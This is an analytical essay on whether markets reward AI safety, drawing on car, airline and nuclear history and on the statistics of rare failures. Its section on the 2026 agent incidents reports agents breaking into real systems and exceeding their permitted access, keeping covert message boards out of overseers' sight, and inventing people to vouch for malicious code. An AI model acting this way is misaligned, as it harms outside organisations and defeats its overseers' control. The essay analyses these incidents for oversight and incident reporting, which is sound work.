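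Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Any embarrassment a poor grade might cause wasn't enough to stop them. These companies still took the top four places in the July edition, so a customer who looked only at the ranking would have missed the change.

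A buyer can see a developer's caution as a defect. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. NDTV reports that the Pentagon also banned the company over their disagreements about AI safety. The dispute had nothing to do with a rating, and a military isn't a typical customer.

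To find out whether AI ratings influence ordinary customers, researchers would need to use Duong and Scott's method and compare sales of models with similar test results but different grades. Raters could help by publishing their grade thresholds and changing them occasionally. The Future of Life Institute's experts weigh the evidence using their own judgement, which is reasonable for such a difficult subject but makes the effect of a grade harder to separate from the effect of everything else customers know about a company.

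### Whose safety the buyer pays for

Even if AI ratings became as good as crash tests and as prominent as the Top Safety Pick badge, buyers would have much less reason to act on them. A crash rating measures how well a car protects the people inside it, who are often the buyer and the buyer's children, whereas much of the harm that people fear from AI would fall on strangers.

Even for cars, better safety information can protect buyers while making the public less safe. A heavier car protects its own occupants better but is more dangerous to everyone else. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raises the risk of death in the other by about 31 percent of its average level. Crash ratings don't reflect this because the tests use a fixed barrier, and hitting one is like hitting a car of the same weight. Ratings that included weight would reflect the buyer's own risk more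 accurately, but they would also lead buyers to choose heavier cars. Duong and Scott put the immediate cost to other people at up to $215 million in traffic deaths.

Buying a safer AI model may not directly reduce the danger. Suppose a law firm is choosing between two models that summarise contracts equally well, but one has much better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. The lawyers have no interest in building a weapon, and anyone who does will use the other model. Choosing the safer model gives its developer some extra revenue, but the other model remains available. If the better filters occasionally refuse an innocent request, the firm has a small reason to prefer the less careful developer.

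Customers do have good reasons to pay for other kinds of safety:

| Property | Who suffers if it is missing | Buyer's own reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Mostly the buyer | Strong |
| Security of the buyer's data | The buyer and its clients | Strong |
| Agents that stay within their instructions | The buyer, and sometimes outsiders | Strong for damage to its own systems, weaker for damage to others |
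| Refusal to help with weapons | Strangers | Weak |
| Protection of the model from thieves | The developer and strangers | Weak |
| Safe testing before release | Strangers | Almost none |

Ratings could do a lot of good in the first three rows. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its customers' records, but it can't easily check this itself, so a trustworthy score would be useful. Agents have increased the overlap between private and public safety, since a model that ignores its instructions may be as likely to delete the bank's files as to attack someone else's server.

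The overlap is smallest before a model goes on sale. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI's customers weren't involved, and the model they were paying for worked no worse afterwards. Some might have switched to another developer in protest, but each would have borne all the expense and effort of switching for a tiny share of the benefit.

Insurers could have a stronger interest in safety ratings than buyers do. A car insurer often has to pay for injuries in the other car as well as its customer's, so it has a financial reason to care about both. Companies that insure businesses against harm from AI would have a similar reason to study ratings and charge businesses less for using safer models, but only if courts held those businesses responsible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists whether developers or their customers should be accountable among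 the open questions about AI. If only developers are held responsible, a business has no liability to insure against and no discount to gain from choosing a safer model.

Governments might also choose safer AI, because they buy a lot of software and are supposed to protect people other than the buyer. A health ministry could refuse to buy from any developer with a failing grade, and a large enough contract would give the developer a reason to improve. The ministry would have to choose its rating carefully, because if the rating mostly measured policies and disclosure, the easiest way for a developer to win the contract would be to write a better policy.

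## Whether the first company to adopt safety gains customers

Even without a safety rating, a company can adopt a safety measure before its competitors, advertise it and hope customers will pay for it. If this usually works, lawmakers have less need to mandate such measures. The standard examples are Ford, whose safety campaign supposedly failed, and Volvo, whose reputation for safety has lasted more than sixty years. Airlines have largely stopped mentioning safety in their advertising.

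### Ford's short campaign

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with full-page advertisements about safety. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that would collapse slowly in a crash, and buyers could pay extra for padding and lap belts. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

The usual verdict on Ford's 1956 safety campaign is that buyers didn't care. The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, says that the campaign did not increase sales and that many people in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell." Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, had championed the campaign. Henry Ford II reportedly grumbled that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars," according to Arbel.

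The sales figures don't justify such a harsh verdict. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US highway safety agency, reports that Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956. He also says that Ford's sales fell by 25.5 percent and the industry's by 26.6 percent, but his own unit counts put the industry's fall at about 15 percent, which would mean that Ford lost market share. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an article on the car-history site Mac's Motor City Garage, concludes that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet, which is probably the safest reading.

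Ford's optional safety equipment sold better than the legend suggests. Buyers ordered padding on 45 percent of 1956 Fords. Ford claimed that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, though Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2 percent. Only 4 percent of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford might have sold more belts if it could have obtained them. It needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers who had been making about 50 a month.

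Someone who ordered a seat belt with a new Ford might have bought the Ford anyway. In Ford's own questionnaire, 14 percent of buyers named safety as their most important reason for choosing the car. Some Ford officials believed that the safety campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, but that estimate depends on how many cars they had expected to sell without it.

Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own, so there was some reason to expect a bad year for Ford, and its safety campaign may have prevented a loss of market share. The campaign was also short. In late January 1956, Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety, and the new advertisements appeared in March. Ronan, relying heavily on Ralph Nader, describes General Motors executives pressing their former colleagues at Ford to drop the theme because they thought talk of crashes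 would put people off driving.

Ford's safety campaign can't settle whether safety sells, because it lasted only about six months, in a year when the main competitor had a fresher-looking car. Ronan thinks Ford's experience shows that safety does sell, but his own table shows Ford's share rising further in 1957, to 30.4 percent, after the company had gone back to advertising style and horsepower.

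Ford's offer of seat belts did affect competitors. General Motors had said it would not offer belts, but changed its mind by late autumn 1955. This benefited the public but left Ford with less to set it apart. Shoppers also couldn't tell a good belt from a bad one. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts sold as options for Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

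### What Volvo gained by giving its belt away

Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, starting with two models in the Nordic countries. Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* says that the company left the patent open for others to use. This meant that the belt itself would not set Volvos apart for long, especially once US law required shoulder belts.

Volvo kept its reputation for safety after it lost its early lead. Hogg (2024), in *Struggling Volvo Cars says 'safety is our superpower'*, describes a premium brand popular with young families, whose executives still regarded safety as the main reason to pay more for a Volvo. Most of the article's evidence comes from those executives. It also reports that Volvo's shares had fallen to a record low as demand for electric cars slowed, so a strong safety brand didn't protect the company from the effects of moving into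 them at the wrong time.

Evidence from outside Volvo is limited. The insurers' survey of Volvo dealers covered only a one-week jump in sales, which can't explain how the brand grew. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Volvo found buyers who would pay for safety and kept them for decades. Being first wasn't enough by itself. The American carmaker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, ten years before Volvo's, and found a year later that only 1,000 of the belts had been used.

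### Why airlines went quiet

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their marketing because it reminds passengers that they might crash. She draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines were following unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements.

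According to other accounts, airlines stopped advertising safety much later. Linshi (2015), in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, says that airlines often mentioned safety in the 1920s and 1930s, when they had to persuade people to fly at all, and that the habit lasted until the late 1980s. Pan Am was then advertising its security while terrorists threatened transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, thinks that attack finally persuaded airlines to stop making such claims. Fly the Branded Skies, a blog about airline marketing, also cites advertisements from the 1930s and 1940s that praised airlines' safety records.

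Both accounts could be true, since an airline could advertise its safety record and still leave mountains out of its pictures. Popp's article, *Commercial pacification*, describes how advertisers from the 1920s to the 1970s worked hard to calm people's fear of flying, which the advertisers regarded as feminine or immature. According to the blog, a marketing professor wrote in 1942 that surveys had found fear was the main reason people didn't fly, far ahead of cost.

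Another, more practical reason for the later silence is that an airline would struggle to prove it was safer than another. Suppose one airline has a fatal accident every twenty years on average and a competitor of the same size has one every ten years. The safer airline has about a 61 percent chance of avoiding a fatal accident for a decade, and the other has about a 37 percent chance. A passenger could therefore learn very little from a clean ten-year record, and an airline that advertised one could still have a crash soon afterward.

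An airline also can't count on gaining passengers when a competitor crashes. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) studied the share prices of airlines that weren't involved in a crash and found signs that customers switched to direct competitors, but also that the crash hurt other airlines. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that competitors' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after crashes with many.

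Share prices reflect what investors expect passengers to do, but passenger numbers show a similar pattern. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which covers 1984 to 1997, found that after a crash at a large airline, passengers did not switch to other large airlines, and small airlines lost passengers.

### What makes a safety brand pay

A reputation for safety is most likely to attract customers when they can see the safety feature, when it protects them personally, and when an accident at one company doesn't scare them away from the whole industry. Volvo met all three conditions, because its customers could see the seat belt, it protected their own families, and people don't stop driving after a fatal crash in another company's car. Airlines protect their passengers too, but passengers can't judge an airline's maintenance, and a bad crash makes people nervous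 about every airline.

Ford's belts had the same three advantages as Volvo's, but Ford gained little or nothing from them, so those advantages aren't enough to win customers. The obvious difference is that Volvo stuck with safety for decades.

AI developers are in a worse position than Volvo to attract customers through safety. Customers can see a chatbot refuse a request, but they can't see how well the developer protects the model from theft, and much of the protection that safety measures provide goes to people other than the customer. If AI accidents affect the industry as plane crashes affect airlines, a small failure at one developer might send its customers to a more careful one, while a disaster would hurt all developers. That would give a careful developer a commercial reason to want its competitors regulated, apart from any wish to keep new companies out of the market.

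### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic is the frontier developer most closely identified with safety, and its business has grown very fast. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025) reported that it was on course to end 2025 with annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) of nearly $10 billion, more than ten times its 2024 revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cited a single unnamed source as saying that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

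Safety did attract some customers to Anthropic. An executive at Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that its own customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety tests support their view.

But most of Kahn's examples are about Claude's ability. The design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because it wrote better code, but still used OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found that Claude was better at spreadsheets and presentations. Kahn writes that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, particularly coding. Competitors' models were considerably cheaper, but he says most businesses were willing to pay extra for even slightly better accuracy on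 important tasks.

The two explanations overlap because Anthropic's executives count reliability as part of safety. A model that follows instructions and rarely makes things up is in one sense safer, but it is also a better product. Customers who pay for reliability aren't necessarily paying for precautions against biological weapons.

The timing of Anthropic's growth doesn't show whether safety attracted customers either. Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, greatly increased sales after it appeared in February 2025. But *Two Anthropics* (2026), a blog post, says that revenue had already grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024.

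Market-share surveys offer limited evidence on this question. The one Kahn cites puts Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third and OpenAI's at 25 percent, but it comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes it. A survey by an organization with no stake in any developer would be more trustworthy, but researchers would also have to find out why each buyer chose as it did. Asking whether safety mattered wouldn't be enough, because few buyers would say no. It would be better to ask which model came second and why it lost, or to observe what customers do when circumstances change.

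| What happens | If customers came for safety | If customers came for coding |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor releases a better coding model | Most stay | Many leave |
| Anthropic weakens a safety promise | Some leave | Almost nobody leaves |
| A less careful competitor cuts its price for an equally able model | Many keep paying more for Claude | Most switch |
| Sales grow at different rates across industries | Banks and hospitals grow fastest | Software companies grow fastest |

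Events in late 2025 almost tested the first row. New models from OpenAI and Google beat Claude on some coding measures, but in late November, before it was clear whether customers would leave, Anthropic released a model that regained the lead on most of those measures.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (the US Department of War) over surveillance and autonomous weapons provided a different test in early 2026. The department wanted to loosen restrictions already in its contract, and declared the company a "supply-chain risk" when Anthropic refused. On 26 March a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party during its lawsuit. According to *Two Anthropics*, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and also found that it had violated due process.

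The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's sales overall. Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026) reports Amodei saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (roughly threefold in three months), when the company had planned for tenfold a year. The publicity may have attracted some customers and frightened off others, such as military suppliers, but total growth doesn't show the size of either effect. Still, Anthropic grew after keeping an unpopular safety restriction and losing a powerful customer, so a safety commitment needn't ruin a company's business, at least when its product is in great demand.

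### Whether talking about danger backfires

Gioino thinks Amodei is repeating the airlines' mistake. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked questions such as whether AI can be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino believes engineers and business buyers see Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, but the public takes them to mean that all AI is dangerous.

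The public is uneasy about AI. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, a sharp rise from a year earlier. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. But these polls are about AI in general, and she offers no evidence that Anthropic's warnings changed anyone's mind. Amodei blames the unease on the industry, which he says has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and the polls can't show which of them is right.

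The airline comparison is also limited because passengers would rather not think about crashing, while a bank that buys software employs people to think about what could go wrong. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so alarming the public is probably less risky for it than for an airline. The risk would be greater for a developer that relied on ordinary consumers.

### A promise to pause

Amodei and his co-founders hoped that if Anthropic built leading models and published good safety practices, customers and researchers would favour it and competitors would have to copy its practices. Anthropic called this a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, much as General Motors followed Ford in offering seat belts. But *Two Anthropics* points out that the two companies may have been responding to the same regulatory pressure as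 Anthropic, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they copied it.

A company that starts a race on safety has to keep its own promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

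Anthropic's reason, as that headline suggests, was that its competitors would carry on while it paused. This follows from its founders' argument for building the company, that careful developers have to stay at the frontier or careless ones will decide how the technology develops. If a pause only handed the lead to a less careful company, it might not make anyone safer.

*Two Anthropics* takes the change as a sign that safety has become a constraint on the company, not a lasting advantage. It quotes Anthropic's description of the new framework as one that "can and will change", and predicts that the company's models will lose ground to those of less constrained competitors. That hasn't happened so far. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led a general index of model ability, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). But Anthropic has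 kept up partly by loosening the constraint, so its success doesn't show that it could have stayed competitive under the old pledge.

The criticism of the pledge is harder to answer. Pausing sets back a company with a large lead much less than one in a close race. Anthropic's new policy no longer promises a pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. That may be sensible for one company, but it weakens the case that market rewards will hold an early adopter to its commitments.

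Customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the change, since its revenue multiplied in the following months. This suggests that few of them had chosen Anthropic because of the pledge, but only weakly, because the court ruling against the Pentagon came a month after the change. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had given up one safety commitment and fought the government over another, so a customer who cared about safety could have found reasons both to leave and to stay. Many customers probably never heard about the pledge.

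Arbel's tax credits and prizes might make keeping such promises more rewarding, but they would have to be large to compensate a company for losing its lead. California's SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it requires developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them decide what to promise.

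## Learning from failures when severe ones are rare

Road deaths are so common that researchers can learn a great deal by counting them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, reports that crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people and injured about 2.3 million in 2013. An investigator who suspects a weak door latch can compare hundreds of crashes in which the latch gave way with hundreds in which it held.

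Large totals also help researchers tell whether a rule has worked. If deaths happen independently, chance moves the yearly total by roughly its square root, which for the 32,719 deaths in 2013 is about 181, or 0.6 percent. RAND gives 35,092 deaths for 2015, an increase of 2,373, which is far too large to be chance. Extra driving explains part of the rise, because deaths per mile grew more slowly than deaths. A rule that saves 1,000 lives a year should likewise be detectable once researchers have allowed for changes in driving.

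If an industry averages four fatal accidents a year, a year with only two after a new rule takes effect is weak evidence that the rule worked, because even a useless rule would have a 24 percent chance of a year that good. No AI disaster of the kind Kolt describes has happened so far, so estimates of how likely one is have to start from disaster-free records and smaller failures.

### What a clean record proves

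Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean test, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

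*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If testers see no failures in *n* runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 3 percent. If the testers see one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

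Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of this formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which matches their answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and kill 96 people if the cars were as deadly as human drivers.

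An AI developer can run tests much faster than that. But if it tests a model one million times and sees no dangerous failures, the true rate could still be three in a million. If customers then start 100 million runs a day, the clean test is consistent with anywhere from zero to 300 dangerous failures a day. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean runs, and to lower it to one a year, about 110 billion. A person or another program would also have to check every run for failures.

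All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that testers must choose cases that represent what users will do. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one setting to the other. The assumption is weaker still for AI, because an attacker searches for the rare request that works instead of picking requests at random, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

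### Why cars are the wrong comparison

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it may be impossible to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the roads. That is tolerable for cars because a crash usually kills a few people at most, so a regulator can allow them on the roads, count the deaths and order changes. Americans learned how much seat belts help in roughly this way.

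Waiting for enough accidents to learn from would be unacceptable for a product that might kill thousands of people in one accident, let alone one whose worst failure might be irreversible. Airliners and nuclear reactors are therefore better comparisons for AI. Their builders and regulators faced this problem and developed ways to study accidents that hadn't happened yet.

### Fault trees, precursors and confessions

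Engineers can use a fault tree to estimate how often a rare accident will happen without waiting for it to happen. They start with the accident, such as a reactor losing cooling, and work backwards through what would have to go wrong to cause it, until every branch ends in a part whose failure rate they already know. Suppose the main pump fails once in 100 years and the backup fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the reactor loses both pumps about once in 100,000 years.

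A fault tree underestimates risk if it omits an event that can disable several parts at once. If a tree estimates that both pumps will fail together once in 100,000 years, adding a flood that disables both once in 10,000 years makes the estimated risk eleven times as high. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators together.

Precursor analysis starts from events that happened. For example, a plant's main pump might fail and its backup start. Nobody is hurt, but the plant would have lost its cooling if the backup had also failed. Analysts use the fault tree to estimate the chance of that second failure, here one in 1,000. Ten such events in 1,000 years of reactor operation would add up to 0.01 expected accidents, or one in 100,000 years. The US nuclear regulator has run a programme of this kind since 1979.

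The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 had an almost exact precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Little harm followed because they found the open valve in about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging clearer instructions for operators, but no such instructions reached other plants. At Three Mile Island, a similar valve stuck open in a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the cooling water, but they took more than two hours to find the open valve, and about half the core melted.

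The US began collecting reports of aviation near misses after a similar failure to pass on a warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't hear about it. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report, so the reports are much less useful for measuring hazards than for finding them.

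### What two papers from 1993 ruled out

These methods work less well for software, which doesn't wear out like a pump. Software fails because of design mistakes, usually when an unusual combination of events exposes one, and anyone who had foreseen the mistake would have fixed it.

Airliner designers commonly aimed for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that a requirement this strict for some safety-critical systems had prompted their earlier paper.

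They then asked what testing could show. If you know nothing about a program except that it has run for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, you would first have to observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. If someone tests a program for 1,000 hours and claims it will run for a million without failing, nearly all of their confidence comes from what they believed before the test.

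Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even testing 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

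Adding a backup program is less effective than adding a second pump, because programs written by separate teams for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two AI filters would probably also fail on the same requests. Suppose each filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and a request that gets past the first has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the second. Together they miss one in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

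A developer's record of releasing many models without a disaster is some evidence that its next release will be safe, and Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for how much. If you knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has succeeded all *n* times, your estimate of the probability that it will succeed next time should be (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe releases that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the eleventh will fail. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones.

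Neither paper claims that very reliable software is impossible. Some products have proved extremely reliable over years of use in many copies, but nobody could have shown this before release. Testing can still support modest claims about reliability. Butler and Finelli found one exception to this limit, a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can be given them quickly in testing. An AI agent that guards a seldom-used emergency control might qualify, but a chatbot with millions of daily users wouldn't.

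*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and argues that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Fault trees may be an example. Engineers can draw one for the computers and networks around a model because they understand those parts, but they have no list of the ways the model itself might go wrong. Learning from near misses is more promising, and AI developers had plenty of them in 2026.

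### The agent incidents of 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed that agents were accessing the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another, when each should have been working alone. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff allowed the test to continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the tests resumed after the security team repaired the system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who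 handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what their communication meant. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

Much as at Davis-Besse, people in one part of the organisation had seen a problem that people in another part needed to know about. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". Two research organisations, METR and Redwood, examined the break-in independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May and June, which a precursor analyst would most want to study.

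OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic initially reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

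When there were signs that the targets were real, the oldest model recognised this and carried on, while the newest recognised it and stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

The Medicare case in Australia did less damage and took longer to come to light. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed the government at a publicly available address on 10 September. OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have been revealed without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian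 inquiry* adds that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that official emails and texts also show delays within the Australian government.

The fourth case happened at a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

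| Incident | Began | Tester found out | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | A security alert, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April | 24 July | A search of old test records |
| Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | A review of past incidents |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a test system |

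OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's search, which is how incident reporting should work. But the two longest delays ended only because a developer searched its own files, so there may well be other incidents that nobody has looked for.

### What 10 runs out of 122 can tell us

Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error of this share is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/122. The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* within 1.96 standard errors of 8.2 percent, which here runs from 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

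The rate of about one run in twelve can't be generalized to AI agents overall, because it comes from unusual test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Ordinary customers can't buy the models in this form. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

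The interval is also too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The rate also differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the 10 runs, which is 21 percent of the 43 it made. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 runs, and the other five models together had none in 44. If AISI had tested Mythos 5 less often, the overall rate would have been lower even if every model had behaved the same.

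Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's, but the two are hard to compare because AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope, and the organisations gave their models different tasks and different internet access. AI testers have not yet agreed on what to count or what to divide it by, as states have with road deaths per mile driven.

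### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but the laws mostly concern harm that has already happened.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury after loss of control, or after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this clearly raises catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
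| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days for a first report |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | No required list of incidents |

The Medicare case would be hard to fit into either column. The Hugging Face break-in might count in California as deceiving the developer, but that category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test provokes an escape. A warning like the one in late May, when agents had only found the internet and begun leaving notes, probably wouldn't count anywhere. In aviation, NASA seeks reports of that sort of event.

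Most of what outsiders know about failures in 2026 therefore comes from documents that developers and AISI chose to publish. International records add little. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes the breaches only in a short AI-written summary. The summary is enough to count the incident, but an engineer trying to prevent the next one would need to know the sequence of events and which safeguards failed.

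Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. But developers also have reasons not to report incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Aviation regulators reduced the fear of reporting by promising leniency to individual pilots, who have little to gain from breaking a rule. But a company that expected forgiveness for every incident it reported might take more risks. A sensible compromise would protect the report and the engineer who files it, while leaving the company liable for any damage.

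### Why insurers struggle to set a price

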